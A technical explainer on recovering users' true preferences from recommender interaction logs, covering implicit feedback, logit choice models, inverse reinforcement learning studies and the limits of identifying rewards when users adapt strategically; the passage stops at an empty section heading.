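# Recovering users' true preferences from interaction logs when users adapt to the recommending system

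## What does a platform record, and what is it meant to reveal?

A recommender system is software that selects the few videos, songs, news stories or products a person will see next from a stock too large for anyone to browse. Selecting well requires an estimate of what that person likes, which the companies that run these systems seldom get by asking. They infer it from behaviour, mostly clicks, viewing time and purchases. But all this behaviour takes place inside the system, which determines what the person can respond to and may change their tastes over months of recommendations. The person may also know that each response will affect what they see next. To recover a user's true preferences from such a record, an analyst has to separate what the user wanted from what the system caused.

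Researchers do not agree on what "true preferences" are. Many mean the value a person gets from an item while watching or hearing it. Others mean the tastes the person would have had without the system's influence, or the choices the person would stand by on reflection. The usual methods start from the first definition.

### One evening as a log

An interaction log is the record of what a system showed a user and what the user did in response. An invented session on a video service might leave these rows:

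| Time | On the screen | What the user did |
|---|---|---|
| 20:14:00 | Home page with four thumbnails: a pasta recipe, a football clip, a kitten, a lesson in sharpening knives | Clicked the recipe after 6 seconds |
| 20:14:06 | Pasta recipe (40 seconds long) | Watched 38 seconds, pressed "like" |
| 20:14:44 | Kitten (15 seconds) | Watched 45 seconds, three times through |
| 20:15:29 | Football clip (25 seconds) | Swiped it away after 2 seconds |
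| 20:15:31 | Knife lesson (180 seconds) | Closed the app after 12 seconds |
| 08:02:10, next day | Home page with four new thumbnails | Opened the app again |

Real logs have much the same shape. Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues (2026) released *VK-LSVD*, six months of records from the short-video service of VK, a Russian social network. The data cover 10 million users and 19.6 million videos in about 40.8 billion rows, each for one video shown to one user. Each row contains the seconds watched, the context (feed or search, type of device) and yes-or-no fields for a like, a dislike, a share, a bookmark, a click on the author's profile and a look at the comments. Watching time averages 21 seconds per row. Some platforms combine several activities in one record. The data for the *KUAISHOU Explorer LLM-Rec Challenge 2026* (2026), a competition built on logs from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou,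 include each user's short videos, purchases, advertisements and live streams together.

Two features of the session came from the system and not from the user. One is exposure, the items the system showed the user; at 20:14:00 that was four thumbnails out of millions of videos. The other is the recommender policy, the rule a system uses to choose what to show, given the user's history. Some such rule put a kitten after the pasta. Public datasets often omit one or both. Pérez Maurera, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues (2020), in *ContentWise Impressions*, presented their film and television data as distinctive partly because it included impressions, the recommendations shown on the user's screen. KuaiRand, a widely used dataset from Kuaishou, has watch times, likes and complaints but lacks the platform's ranking scores and the explicit order of its recommendations, according to *You Don't Bring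 Me Flowers* (2025), a paper on unwanted recommendations. Someone using KuaiRand can see that a user skipped a football clip but cannot tell how highly the system had scored it.

### What counts as a sign of liking

Researchers divide responses into explicit feedback, in which a user states a preference directly, for example with a star rating, and implicit feedback, which is behaviour such as viewing or buying from which the system infers a preference. They disagree about how to classify some responses. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, count a like as implicit, whereas Poslavsky and colleagues count it as explicit. Li and colleagues also interviewed 34 users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, and found that people sometimes skip or click on purpose to send the system a message. They call this intentional implicit feedback.

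Explicit feedback is rare, however one distinguishes it from implicit feedback, and nearly everything else in a log is implicit. In the VK data, about 2.9% of rows have a like and roughly 0.03% have a dislike. The share of users who ever give negative feedback varies widely by platform. In the KuaiRand sample, about 29% of users did so on at least one video.

The classic paper on implicit feedback, *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008), describes a recommender for television shows built from viewing histories alone. It notes that these histories contain no reliable dislikes, because someone who did not watch a show may never have heard of it. Positive signs are noisy too, since a buyer may want a gift for someone else and a viewer may have fallen asleep with the set on. Watching something more often need not mean liking it more, since a person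 may watch a favourite film once and a passable series every week. The recommender therefore derives two values from each observation, a preference and a confidence. Preference is 1 if the person watched any of the show and 0 otherwise. Confidence, which serves as the weight on that preference, is 1 + 40r, where r is the amount watched and one full viewing counts as 1. A show that someone watched 70% of the way through gets a preference of 1 with weight 29, and a show the person never started gets a preference of 0 with weight 1.

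A feed that plays one video at a time, as *KuaiRec* (2022) describes Kuaishou's, removes some of this ambiguity because the log shows when a user skips a video. The analyst still has to decide how much watching counts as liking, and published rules differ widely. One of the baseline methods that Poslavsky and colleagues ran treats anything over 10 seconds as positive. *KuaiRec* sets the threshold at twice the length of the video. Elsewhere in their paper, Poslavsky and colleagues ignore watch time and require a like or an opened comment section, with no dislike. The choice of rule changes what the user appears to like before any preference model is applied. In the invented session, the 10-second rule makes the recipe, the kitten and the knife lesson positive, the *KuaiRec* rule leaves only the kitten, and the last rule leaves only the recipe.

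All these rules measure engagement, which is activity such as clicks, likes and time spent, whether or not the user values it. Examples of engagement without value are easy to find. In *Reweighting Clicks with Dwell Time in Recommendation*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2023) measured dwell time, the interval between a click and the exit, for articles on the Chinese service WeChat. Nearly 19% of clicks led to a dwell time of less than 15 seconds, and they attribute part of the problem with clicks to misleading headlines. A longer visit doesn't reliably show that the user valued the item either. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a viewer who opens a promising video, watches for a while and regrets it, and they observe that most systems would log this as a success.

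### From choices to values

Engagement is meant to reveal the user reward, also called utility, a function that scores how much a user values each item or outcome. This function can't be observed directly. Economists since Paul Samuelson in 1938 have inferred it from people's choices, an approach they call revealed preference. If a shopper could have had either of two goods and chose the first, the shopper valued it at least as much as the second.

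Inferring preferences from choices requires assumptions about the chooser. *Debiasing or regularisation?*, a 2022 article on behavioural economics, lists four that welfare economists once shared: a person can rank every pair of outcomes, the rankings are consistent with one another, they do not depend on irrelevant features of the situation, and choices reveal them. Behavioural research then found systematic violations of consistency and of independence from context. On a video service, an item's position on the page is one feature that should be irrelevant. Researchers also disagree about whether preferences exist before a choice or people construct them on the spot. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, a laboratory study, leaves this question open and uses "revealed" for any inference from observed choice, whatever the preference's origin.

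Even a person with settled tastes will not choose the same way every time. A choice model handles this by linking preferences to the probability of each choice, and by far the most common one is the logit model:

P(choose x) = exp(β · v(x)) / Σ exp(β · v(y))

Here v(x) is the value of option x, the sum runs over every option y on offer, and β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. In ACCESS Magazine, the economist Daniel McFadden, who made the model practical, credits earlier work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. Computer scientists call the same formula Boltzmann rationality. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that choice is random at β = 0, and that as β grows without limit the person always takes the best option.

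Suppose the recipe is worth 2 to our user and the kitten 1, and the page offers only those two. With β = 1, the odds in favour of the recipe are exp(2 − 1), or about 2.7 to 1, so the user picks it 73% of the time. With β = 3, the user picks it 95% of the time.

An analyst who doesn't know the values can work backwards from 73 clicks on the recipe and 27 on the kitten. The logarithm of 73/27, which is 0.99, estimates β times the difference in value, with a margin of error of about ±0.44 for a hundred choices. If β is 1, the recipe is worth about 1 more than the kitten; if β is 2, it is worth about 0.5 more, and the analyst cannot tell from the clicks which is right. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) makes the general point that choice data determine only the product of β and the scale of the rewards. Adding the same amount to both values also leaves the choice probabilities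 unchanged, so the clicks don't show whether the user thinks highly of both videos or poorly of both.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the logit formula by starting with a person who settles for good enough. If we fix the average reward that such a person reaches and assume nothing more about how they choose, the logit distribution follows. Pitis derives the formula mainly from the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is available. That condition fails when options resemble one another. In Pitis's example, a language model chooses among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of one another, and the logit rule gives the paraphrases a combined 91% of the probability.

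The same failure can distort an estimate of a user's tastes. Suppose a page shows ten near-identical kitten clips and one recipe to a user who likes kittens and cooking equally. The user picks the recipe half the time and otherwise picks a kitten clip at random, so each kitten clip gets 5% of the clicks. An analyst who applies the logit formula with β = 1 concludes that the recipe is worth 2.3 more than a kitten clip. If the page had shown one of each, the estimated difference for the same user would have been zero.

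### The user as an agent in an environment

The formula so far covers one choice at a time, valued for its own sake. Some entries in a log make little sense on those terms. Pressing "like" may add nothing to a listener's enjoyment of a song, as Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, point out, though it can affect the songs that follow. To represent a choice with consequences, researchers use a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent acting step by step in an environment. With the user as the agent and the recommender system as the environment, its parts are these:

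- S, the states. A state holds whatever matters for what happens next, such as the video now on screen and the user's history.
- A, the actions: watch on, skip, press "like", leave.
- P(s′ | s, a), the transition probabilities. They give the chance that state s′ follows when the user takes action a in state s.
- R(s, a), the user reward from taking action a in state s.
- γ, the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. It is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now.

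The agent tries to maximise the expected total R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the subscripts count steps. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. A user with γ = 0 is a naive user, who responds to each item only according to its immediate value.

In the like button example, pressing the button might take a little effort, a reward of −0.1, and the user might expect it to raise the value of the next video from 1 to 2. At γ = 0.9, the better video adds 0.9 to the value of pressing, for a net gain of 0.8, while at γ = 0 the user gives no weight to the next video and pressing is a net loss of 0.1. The logit formula still applies if we replace v(x) with the long-run value of an action, usually written Q(s, a), which is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

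The recommender policy is part of P, so replacing the policy changes the transitions. A forward-looking user may then act differently even though R has not changed. Cen and colleagues use a similar model, in which a user has a fixed number of interactions with the platform, no discounting, and a belief about the algorithm that may be wrong. Much engineering work instead treats the system as the agent, the user as part of the environment, and a business measure, such as whether the user comes back, as the reward.

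### The exogeneity assumption

Most recommender systems assume that a user's response depends on the item and not on the algorithm that chose it. In symbols, P(response | item, policy) = P(response | item). Cen and colleagues call this the assumption that behaviour is exogenous. Under it, our user would watch the kitten video for 45 seconds whether it came up in a search or after an hour of other kitten videos.

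Engineers train a new policy on a log that an earlier policy produced. Exogeneity is very convenient here because it means the old responses remain valid for the new system. If responses also follow what the user values, engineers can read the log as a long, somewhat noisy list of revealed preferences.

That reading can fail in four ways. Users may act strategically, choosing a response for its effect on later recommendations, as participants in a laboratory experiment by Cen and colleagues did. The system selects which items users can respond to, and the way it presents them affects the responses. Long exposure may change what the user likes, so early and late rows of the same log reflect different tastes. And users may act in ways they do not endorse, as when the people surveyed by Zou and colleagues continued with items they already knew they did not want.

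## How is a user's reward estimated by treating the user as a rational agent?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates the reward that would make an agent's observed sequence of actions rational, or nearly so. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, searching for the behaviour that maximises a known reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early IRL algorithms in 2000, and one early use was to learn a driving style from the behaviour of expert drivers. When applied to an interaction log, IRL treats the user as the agent and estimates the reward R in the decision process described above.

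Such an estimate is hard to check because nobody knows the true reward behind a real log. Researchers either test whether the estimate predicts what users did next, or simulate users with a reward the researchers chose. Only in simulation can they directly test whether the method recovers the reward, and the result applies only to users who behave as the simulation assumes.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

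Most work on user logs uses maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It extends the logit formula from single choices to whole sessions.

The analyst begins by describing each state with a list of numbers, its features. On a video service these might include whether the video on screen is news and how long it lasts. In the basic version the reward is a weighted sum of the features:

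r(s) = θ · φ(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of features of state s, and θ is the list of weights the analyst wants to find. A weight of 0.5 on news means that each news item adds 0.5 to the reward. The feature counts of a session ζ, written φ(ζ), are the sum of the features over its states, and the session's total reward is θ · φ(ζ).

Next comes the assumption that links reward to behaviour:

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · φ(ζ)) / Z(θ)

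Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · φ(ζ)) over every session the user could have had, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two sessions with the same reward are equally likely, and a session worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. Many probability distributions would reproduce the average feature counts in a log. The method uses the exponential one because it has the highest entropy, which gives the method its name and means that probability is spread as evenly as the averages allow.

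The analyst then looks for the weights that make the log most probable. If φ̄ is the average of the feature counts over the logged sessions, the average log-likelihood is

L(θ) = θ · φ̄ − log Z(θ)

To find the maximum, we differentiate. The first term contributes φ̄. Differentiating log Z(θ) multiplies each session's exponential by that session's feature counts and divides the total by Z(θ), which gives the average feature counts that the model expects. The gradient is therefore

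∇L(θ) = φ̄ − E[φ(ζ) | θ]

or observed feature counts minus expected ones. If the log contains more news than the model expects, the weight on news goes up, and if it contains less, the weight goes down. The search stops when the two agree. L(θ) has no lesser peaks on which the search could get stuck.

Suppose the only feature is the number of news items, that a session can contain 0, 1 or 2 of them, that all three kinds of session are equally available, and that the average in the log is 1.5. Write x for exp(θ). The probabilities of the three kinds of session are then in the ratio 1 : x : x², and setting the expected count equal to the observed one gives

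(x + 2x²) / (1 + x + x²) = 1.5

which simplifies to x² − x − 3 = 0. The positive solution is x = (1 + √13)/2, or about 2.30, so θ is about 0.83. A computer would reach the same answer in steps. At θ = 0 the model expects 1 news item per session, which is 0.5 too few. Adding that gap to θ gives 0.5, at which the model expects 1.32 items. Adding the new gap of 0.18 gives 0.68 and an expected count of 1.42, and so on up to 0.83.

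An average of 1 news item per session would have given a weight θ of 0, meaning that the user is indifferent to news, and an average of 0.5 would have given −0.83. If every session had contained two news items, θ would have no finite estimate, because a larger value would always fit better.

The estimate depends on the log only through the average number of news items per session. With the weight θ at 0.83, the model predicts that about 12% of sessions contain no news, 27% contain one item and 62% contain two, which averages 1.5. A log in which half the sessions have one news item and half have two has the same average, so it produces the same weight, even though every session contains news. An analyst can see that the model is wrong for this user by comparing the predicted shares with the real ones, but not from the weight alone. The weight also doesn't show whether a home page crowded with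 news raised the average without any change in the user's taste.

In a real log there are far too many possible sessions to list, so the computer works out the expected counts by solving a planning problem. It computes the long-run value of each action, Q(s, a), and the value of each state, V(s), from a pair of equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

The sum in the first equation runs over the possible next states, and the sum in the second runs over the available actions. The user then takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), which is the logit formula from the previous section with β = 1. Combining these choice probabilities with the system's transition probabilities gives the expected number of visits to each state, and so the expected feature counts. The analyst has to solve the planning problem again each time θ is adjusted, and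 also has to know how the system responds to each action or estimate it from the log.

### Visitors to a museum

In *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions*, Li and de Rijke (2017) applied the method to five months of logs from an archaeological museum. The museum had stations on eight topics, each with three objects that visitors could open in any order, and visitors could enter details such as their age. Of about 21,000 sessions, 4,694 had some interaction and the necessary details. Of these, 3,559 were from adults and 1,135 from children.

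A state in their model combines a topic, an object's place in the order (first, second or third) and a viewing time (under 30 seconds, 30 to 90 seconds, or longer), which makes 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 states. There are eight actions, one for each topic a visitor could turn to next. Li and de Rijke estimated the transition probabilities by counting what followed what in the log, and then fitted the weights separately for adults and children. The topic weights were:

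| Topic | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.36 | 1.50 |
| Religion | 1.05 | 1.22 |
| Entertainment | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Army | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Trade | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Appearance | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Death | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Architecture | −0.71 | 0.27 |

Li and de Rijke conclude that the two groups have different reward functions. They point out that death has a higher weight for children, which they think makes sense because children are more curious about scary things. The table supports this only weakly. Every state has exactly one topic and one place in the order, so adding a constant to all eight topic weights and subtracting it from the three place weights changes no state's reward. Only comparisons within a column therefore mean much, and death ranks seventh of the eight topics for adults and sixth for children.

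The model also defines a visitor's actions too narrowly. It treats only the topic as the visitor's choice, and treats the object and the viewing time as chance events in the museum's response. But visitors also decided which object to open and when to stop viewing it, and those decisions are some of the best evidence of interest in the log.

Weights fitted to a whole log describe that log. The fitting procedure matches the model's feature counts to the observed ones, so a high weight on food mostly reflects how often visitors opened the food objects, adjusted for which states tended to follow which. Li and de Rijke, who describe the experiment as preliminary, did not fit the weights to some of the sessions and predict the rest. They also did not divide the adults at random into two groups to see how much the weights differ by chance. The experiment shows that one can run maximum-entropy IRL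 on a real log and get weights that a curator could discuss, but it does not test whether the method recovers reward or predicts behaviour.

### Redesigning the system around the inferred reward

Once analysts have an estimate of what users want, they can use it to improve the system. Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Data-Driven Objectives to Optimize Interactive Systems*, proposed a procedure for this called the Interactive System Optimizer, or ISO. A longer account by Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives*, sets out the assumptions behind it:

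- The system exists to give users as much value as possible for as little effort as possible.
- It already gives them some value, and its designers can improve it gradually.
- The designers can change how the system responds, but users must still go through certain steps, such as entering payment details before booking a hotel.
- Users continue as long as they are getting some value.
- Users are roughly alike and share one notion of utility.
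- Users try to maximise that utility.
- Users need not give feedback, since their actions are implicit signs of satisfaction or frustration.

Several of these assumptions are doubtful for a commercial feed. Many platforms optimise a business measure, and the survey by Zou and colleagues found that people continued with items they did not want. The assumption of a shared utility is also hard to reconcile with the museum study, in which three of the same researchers argued that different groups have different rewards. They list this assumption among the limitations of ISO.

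ISO works in a loop:

1. Collect sessions and infer the user reward with IRL.
2. Compute how a user with that reward would behave in the current system.
3. Swap the roles of agent and environment. The system is now the agent. Its state is the user's current state together with the action the user has just taken, and its action is to choose the next state. The user's behaviour from step 2 becomes the environment.
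4. Use reinforcement learning to find the system behaviour that earns the most reward for the user, and install it as the new transition probabilities.
5. Let users adapt to the new system, collect fresh sessions and start again.

For a search engine, the user's state might be the start page and the user's action a query. After the swap, the engine's state is the start page plus this query, and its action is to pick a results page. It receives whatever reward the user gets from that page. Without the obligatory steps, the engine could send everyone straight to the most valuable state.

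Li and colleagues tested ISO in simulation, so they knew the true reward. Each simulated system had 64 states and four actions, and a randomly chosen quarter of the states had a reward of 1 while the rest had none. They generated 40 systems and sampled 15,000 sessions, each 30 to 40 steps long, in every round of the loop. They also varied the connection factor, which is the number of states that could follow a given action. They measured success by the state value, which is the total true reward, with later rewards discounted, that a user acting optimally could expect. In one variant of the logs with bad behaviour, some sessions came from contrary users, who always picked the action that an optimal user would be least likely to take.

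| Log used for the estimate | Connection factor 2 | Connection factor 8 | Connection factor 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value before any redesign | 2.92 | 1.98 | 1.50 |
| Optimal users, exact score given for every session | 4.08 | 4.21 | 4.21 |
| Optimal users | 3.86 | 4.04 | 2.45 |
| 20% of sessions from contrary users | 3.83 | 3.94 | 2.52 |
| 60% of sessions from contrary users | 3.71 | 3.41 | 1.92 |

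With optimal users and a connection factor of 8, the value rose from 1.98 to 4.04. Li and colleagues report a 205% improvement, but that is the final value as a percentage of the initial one, and the gain is about 104%. At a connection factor of 32, the value rose from 1.50 to 2.45, a gain of 63%.

The row with exact scores gives a better idea of how much is lost by estimating the reward. When the computer received the true total reward of every session, it could recover the reward function exactly, and the loop then raised the value to 4.21 in both cases. Inference from behaviour alone achieved 92% of that gain at a connection factor of 8 and 35% at a factor of 32. Li and colleagues explain that more connections allow more possible sessions, which makes the reward harder to learn. They also found that the estimates got worse as the loop went on. With many connections, sessions became more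 alike and passed through the same few states, so the log contained less and less information about whether users would have preferred the others.

This tests reward recovery only indirectly, because it scores the redesigned system under the true reward and does not measure how close the estimated reward came to the true one. The results with contrary users suggest that a system can improve a good deal even when the estimate is rough and partly misleading. At a connection factor of 8, the value still rose to 3.41 when most sessions came from users who avoided the best action.

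A second simulation used neural networks instead of tables, with 50-dimensional states and ten actions. Li and colleagues used adversarial IRL, which avoids summing over every possible session and trains a simulated user alongside the reward function. Each training step first adjusts the reward function so that real sessions score higher than simulated ones, then retrains the simulated user to score higher under the new reward. Training ends when the reward function no longer separates the two kinds of session. The loop improved the average return when the true reward followed a simple formula. When the true reward was a randomly initialised network, the improvements were smaller, and in some runs the return fell after the first round. Li and colleagues suspect that useful sessions were hard to collect while the initial system still behaved randomly. They ran only five systems and three rounds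 in this simulation.

Users in ISO's loop adapt to each redesign by working out the best way to behave in the new system, and the next estimate starts from that behaviour. But their true reward stays the same throughout every simulation. A user can learn a shorter route to cooking videos, but cannot come to like cooking because the system kept showing it. If tastes did change, each round would estimate a reward that the previous redesign had helped to create, and the rising value would no longer be easy to interpret. Users also plan only within the current system and never change their behaviour to influence the next redesign.

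Users also adapt by finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes a film viewer who is still learning their own tastes and so picks films that are poor choices by their own standards. The aim is to infer the viewer's reward at each step as the choices improve. Here too, the reward being learned stays fixed while the behaviour changes.

### Predicting clicks

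Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) applied adversarial training to real recommendation data in *Generative Adversarial User Model for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendation System*. In their model, the system displays a page of items and the user clicks on one or none. The reward for a click depends on the item and on the user's previous clicks. For example, someone with no interest in Taylor Swift may hear one of her songs by chance, like it and want more, and may later get bored of her. The reward function stays the same throughout, but the value it assigns to a song changes with the user's history.

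Training sets a behaviour model, which produces simulated clicks, against a reward function. The behaviour model is trained to choose items with a high reward, while the reward function is adjusted to score the real clicks above the simulated ones. Chen and colleagues prove that if the behaviour model's objective also includes an entropy bonus, its best strategy is given by the logit formula, and the procedure amounts to finding the reward function that makes the observed clicks most likely. The update to the reward is again observed minus expected, as in the news example.

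Their user is also naive in the sense defined earlier, and only the recommender plans ahead.

The researchers tested the model on six datasets by measuring how often its top choice on a page was the item the user had clicked. One version of the model came first on four of the six, in three cases by less than a percentage point. On YooChoose, a set of shopping sessions, it was right 53% of the time, compared with 61% for the best competitor. For three of the datasets, the researchers had to invent the page. With the film ratings, they assumed that the user had chosen each film from a display that also held 39 films released around the date of the rating. The reward is therefore estimated as if the user had turned down those 39 films, though the user may never have come across them.

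They also replaced entropy with a different credit term on data from Yelp, a business review site. This improved predictions on all three random splits of the data, by 0.4 to 6 percentage points. Changing the term changes the assumed link between reward and choice, so the same clicks would give different reward estimates.

Chen and colleagues then trained recommender policies with the learned reward. They could not run live experiments, so they fitted another user model to 1,000 people's data from a news service and used it as the test environment. With five items to a page, their policy earned an average reward of 25.4, against 20.9 for the strongest conventional recommender. A policy trained to get clicks, with a reward of plus or minus 1, earned 25.2, and the difference between the two policies is well within the margin of error. The reward in all these figures comes from a fitted model,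 so a policy can score well even if the model misrepresents what people value. The experiments test how well the method predicts clicks on real data, but not whether it recovers users' reward.

In *GraphRAG-IRL*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) bring IRL even closer to ordinary prediction. Their recommender gives every candidate item a reward, turns the rewards into probabilities with the logit formula, and adjusts the rewards to make the user's actual next item more likely. They acknowledge that this is a standard learning-to-rank method and that it is formally the same as maximum-entropy IRL with a single step. The state includes the user's history, but no planning takes place.

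In each test, the model ranked the next item a user had liked or clicked among 99 random ones. The score was NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the closer that item is to the top, with no credit below tenth place. With a linear reward, IRL scored 0.222 on MovieLens film ratings and 0.300 on KuaiRand. Logistic regression, a standard method that evaluates each item separately, scored 0.223 and 0.301. Replacing the linear reward with a small neural network raised the IRL scores to 0.237 and 0.336.

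Liang and colleagues explain this gain in two incompatible ways, attributing it to the neural network in one passage and to the comparison of all candidates at once in another. Deciding between these explanations would require a neural network trained to judge each item separately, which their list of methods doesn't include. Under either explanation, the experiment tests only prediction, and on KuaiRand it predicts clicks, so it doesn't show that the score they call a reward measures value to the user.

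Some recent recommenders aim more directly at satisfaction. *MTRec* (2025) proposes "mental reward models", which use a form of IRL to infer users' internal satisfaction. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) considers this richer than predicting a label for the user's intent, but objects that the result is still a number, which doesn't explain why the person acted.

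### Describing users by their behaviour

Outside recommendation, researchers have used IRL to describe how people behave on social platforms. In *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Schneider and Rizoiu (2025) studied 5.9 million interactions by 662 Reddit users over six years. Their model has 12 states, such as having just received a disagreeing reply, and six actions, such as starting a thread, replying in agreement or waiting. A language model classified each reply as agreeing, neutral or disagreeing. The researchers inferred each user's reward with a neural-network version of maximum-entropy IRL, then used it to compute a policy, a table of the probability of each action in each state.

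They then compared the policies and did not use the rewards again in the main analysis. They grouped similar policies and found five types of user, including 124 "disagreers", who often post disagreeing replies and seldom wait for an answer. Fans of football and of the video game League of Legends behaved alike, though they discussed different things.

These findings describe behaviour, and it isn't obvious that reaching them requires estimating a reward. The data average nearly 9,000 interactions per user, and a policy has only 72 entries, so one could estimate most of each policy by counting. The researchers also suggest that one class of users seems to have disagreement as its goal, but the policies show only that these users disagree often. They might enjoy disagreeing, or they might spend their time in political forums where they find a lot to object to. The study does not test whether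 it recovered any user's actual reward.

### Asking whether any reward fits

All the methods so far assume that the user is maximising something and then estimate what it is. *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak, 2019) first tests whether any utility function could explain the comments and ratings on 140,000 YouTube videos, allowing for the effort of paying attention. In its model, a viewer decides how closely to look at a video, gets an imperfect impression of how popular it is, and chooses the response that seems best given that impression. Economists call this rational inattention. The analyst sees the video's view count and the viewer's response, but not the viewer's impression.

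For the behaviour to be rational in this sense, it has to pass two tests. The first requires that no response would have been better, on average, if the viewer had replaced it everywhere with another:

Σ p(x | a) · [u(x, a) − u(x, b)] ≥ 0

Here x is the video's popularity, a is the response the viewer gave, b is any other response, and p(x | a) is the share of videos receiving response a that have popularity x. The second test requires that viewers could not have raised their total expected utility by swapping the ways they paid attention to different groups of videos.

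A simplified example shows what the first test can establish. Suppose viewers either comment on a video or stay silent, and that popular videos make up 80% of those they comment on and 30% of those they don't. Suppose also that commenting on an obscure video is worth 0.3 less to them than silence. Their comments are rational only if commenting on a popular video is worth at least 0.075 more than silence, because 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.2 × 0.3. Their silences are rational only if it is worth at most 0.7 more, because 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.7 × 0.3. Any value from 0.075 to 0.7 passes the test, so the method returns a set of utility functions rather than a single one.

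Hoiles and colleagues report that commenting in most groups of users was consistent with rational inattention, that people preferred to comment on videos they took to be popular, and that the model predicts commenting behaviour accurately. A utility function that gives every outcome the same value passes both tests on any data, so passing is informative only if the behaviour also fits a utility function that values outcomes differently. The researchers ran robustness checks on each group of videos to see how close the behaviour came to utility maximisation. They tested consistency and prediction but had no independent measure of what viewers valued. Each group also pooled about 3,500 viewers, so a utility function that fits the group need not describe any one of them.

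## When can logs determine what a user wants, even in principle?

More data makes an estimate more precise but doesn't always narrow it to a single answer. A quantity is identified if unlimited data would determine it uniquely under the analyst's assumptions. Even a log long enough to show exactly how often the user takes each action in each state, and how the system responds, is consistent with many different rewards.

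### One log, many rewards

Suppose the user plans ahead with a known discount factor γ and chooses by the logit rule with β = 1. Theorists call this entropy-regularised choice, after the entropy bonus that produces the logit rule in the model of Chen and colleagues. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the user takes action a in state s. The planning equations from the previous section then give

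log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

where E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the next state after action a. The log supplies the left-hand side, but the analyst knows neither r nor V. If we put any function v in place of V and rearrange, we get

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that every choice of v gives a reward that reproduces the observed behaviour exactly, and that no other reward does. The first half is easy to check. If the user has this reward and values future states according to v, then Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s). The value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over the actions, which equals v(s) because the probabilities add up to 1. So v is the value function for this reward, and the user takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − v(s))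 = π(a | s).

The added terms don't change the user's behaviour because they cancel over a session. Each step adds v(s) for the current state and subtracts γv(s′) for the next one, so the discounted total is v(s₀) − γv(s₁) + γv(s₁) − γ²v(s₂) and so on. This leaves only v(s₀), which the user's actions can't affect because it depends only on the starting state.

The museum model in the previous section had 72 states and eight actions, so a reward that depended on both would have 576 values. A perfect log supplies only 72 × 7 = 504 independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. The remaining 72 degrees of freedom are the values of v, one for each state. Li and de Rijke removed much of this freedom by assuming that reward depended only on a few features of the state, but nothing in the log required that assumption.

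Setting v to 0 everywhere gives r = log π, the reward of a naive user who ignores the future. Cao and colleagues point out that a common form of maximum-entropy IRL does this implicitly. The choice is harmless for predicting behaviour under the present system, where all the candidate rewards give the same predictions, but those predictions differ under a new recommender policy.

### What a click reveals

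When the user can only click or ignore, v(s) drops out of the comparison and the log-odds of a click are

log [π(click) / π(ignore)] = r(click) − r(ignore) + γ(E[v after clicking] − E[v after ignoring])

The click rate therefore determines the sum of the item's immediate value and the value of what the click leads to, but not how much each contributes.

Cen and colleagues give the example of an Instagram user who would enjoy a cat video but expects that showing interest would bring nothing but cat videos afterwards. Suppose that watching the video is worth 1 more to the user than ignoring it, but that the user values the resulting feed at 2 less than the current one. Watching then has a net value of −1, and the user watches with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. An analyst who assumes a naive user takes the log-odds, gets −1, and concludes that the user dislikes cat videos.

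Now suppose the user learns that clicks no longer train the feed. The cost disappears, the probability of a click rises to about 0.73, and the log-odds are 1, which is the correct value. The log-odds have risen by 2, the cost that the user had attached to clicking. Neither click rate could have revealed that cost alone, because other explanations fit the first log equally well:

| Explanation | Value of watching | Expected cost to the feed | Clicks before the change | Clicks after the change |
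|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes cats, expects no effect on the feed | −1 | 0 | 27% | 27% |
| Likes cats, expects a flood | 1 | 2 | 27% | 73% |
| Loves cats, expects a worse flood | 3 | 4 | 27% | 95% |

An analyst who doesn't know β can still infer from the two click rates that the discounted loss is twice the value, provided the user is equally consistent before and after. But the analyst can't separate the user's patience, γ, from the expected loss, because a loss of 4 at γ = 0.5 and a loss of 2.5 at γ = 0.8 both come to 2 after discounting.

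Users' choices also depend on what they believe about the algorithm. In the model of Cen and colleagues, a user who thinks the platform tracks viewing time will stop the cat video early, while a user with the same tastes who thinks it tracks only likes will watch to the end without liking it. The transition probabilities an analyst estimates from the log describe how the system actually responds, which may differ from how users think it responds.

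### The same user under two systems

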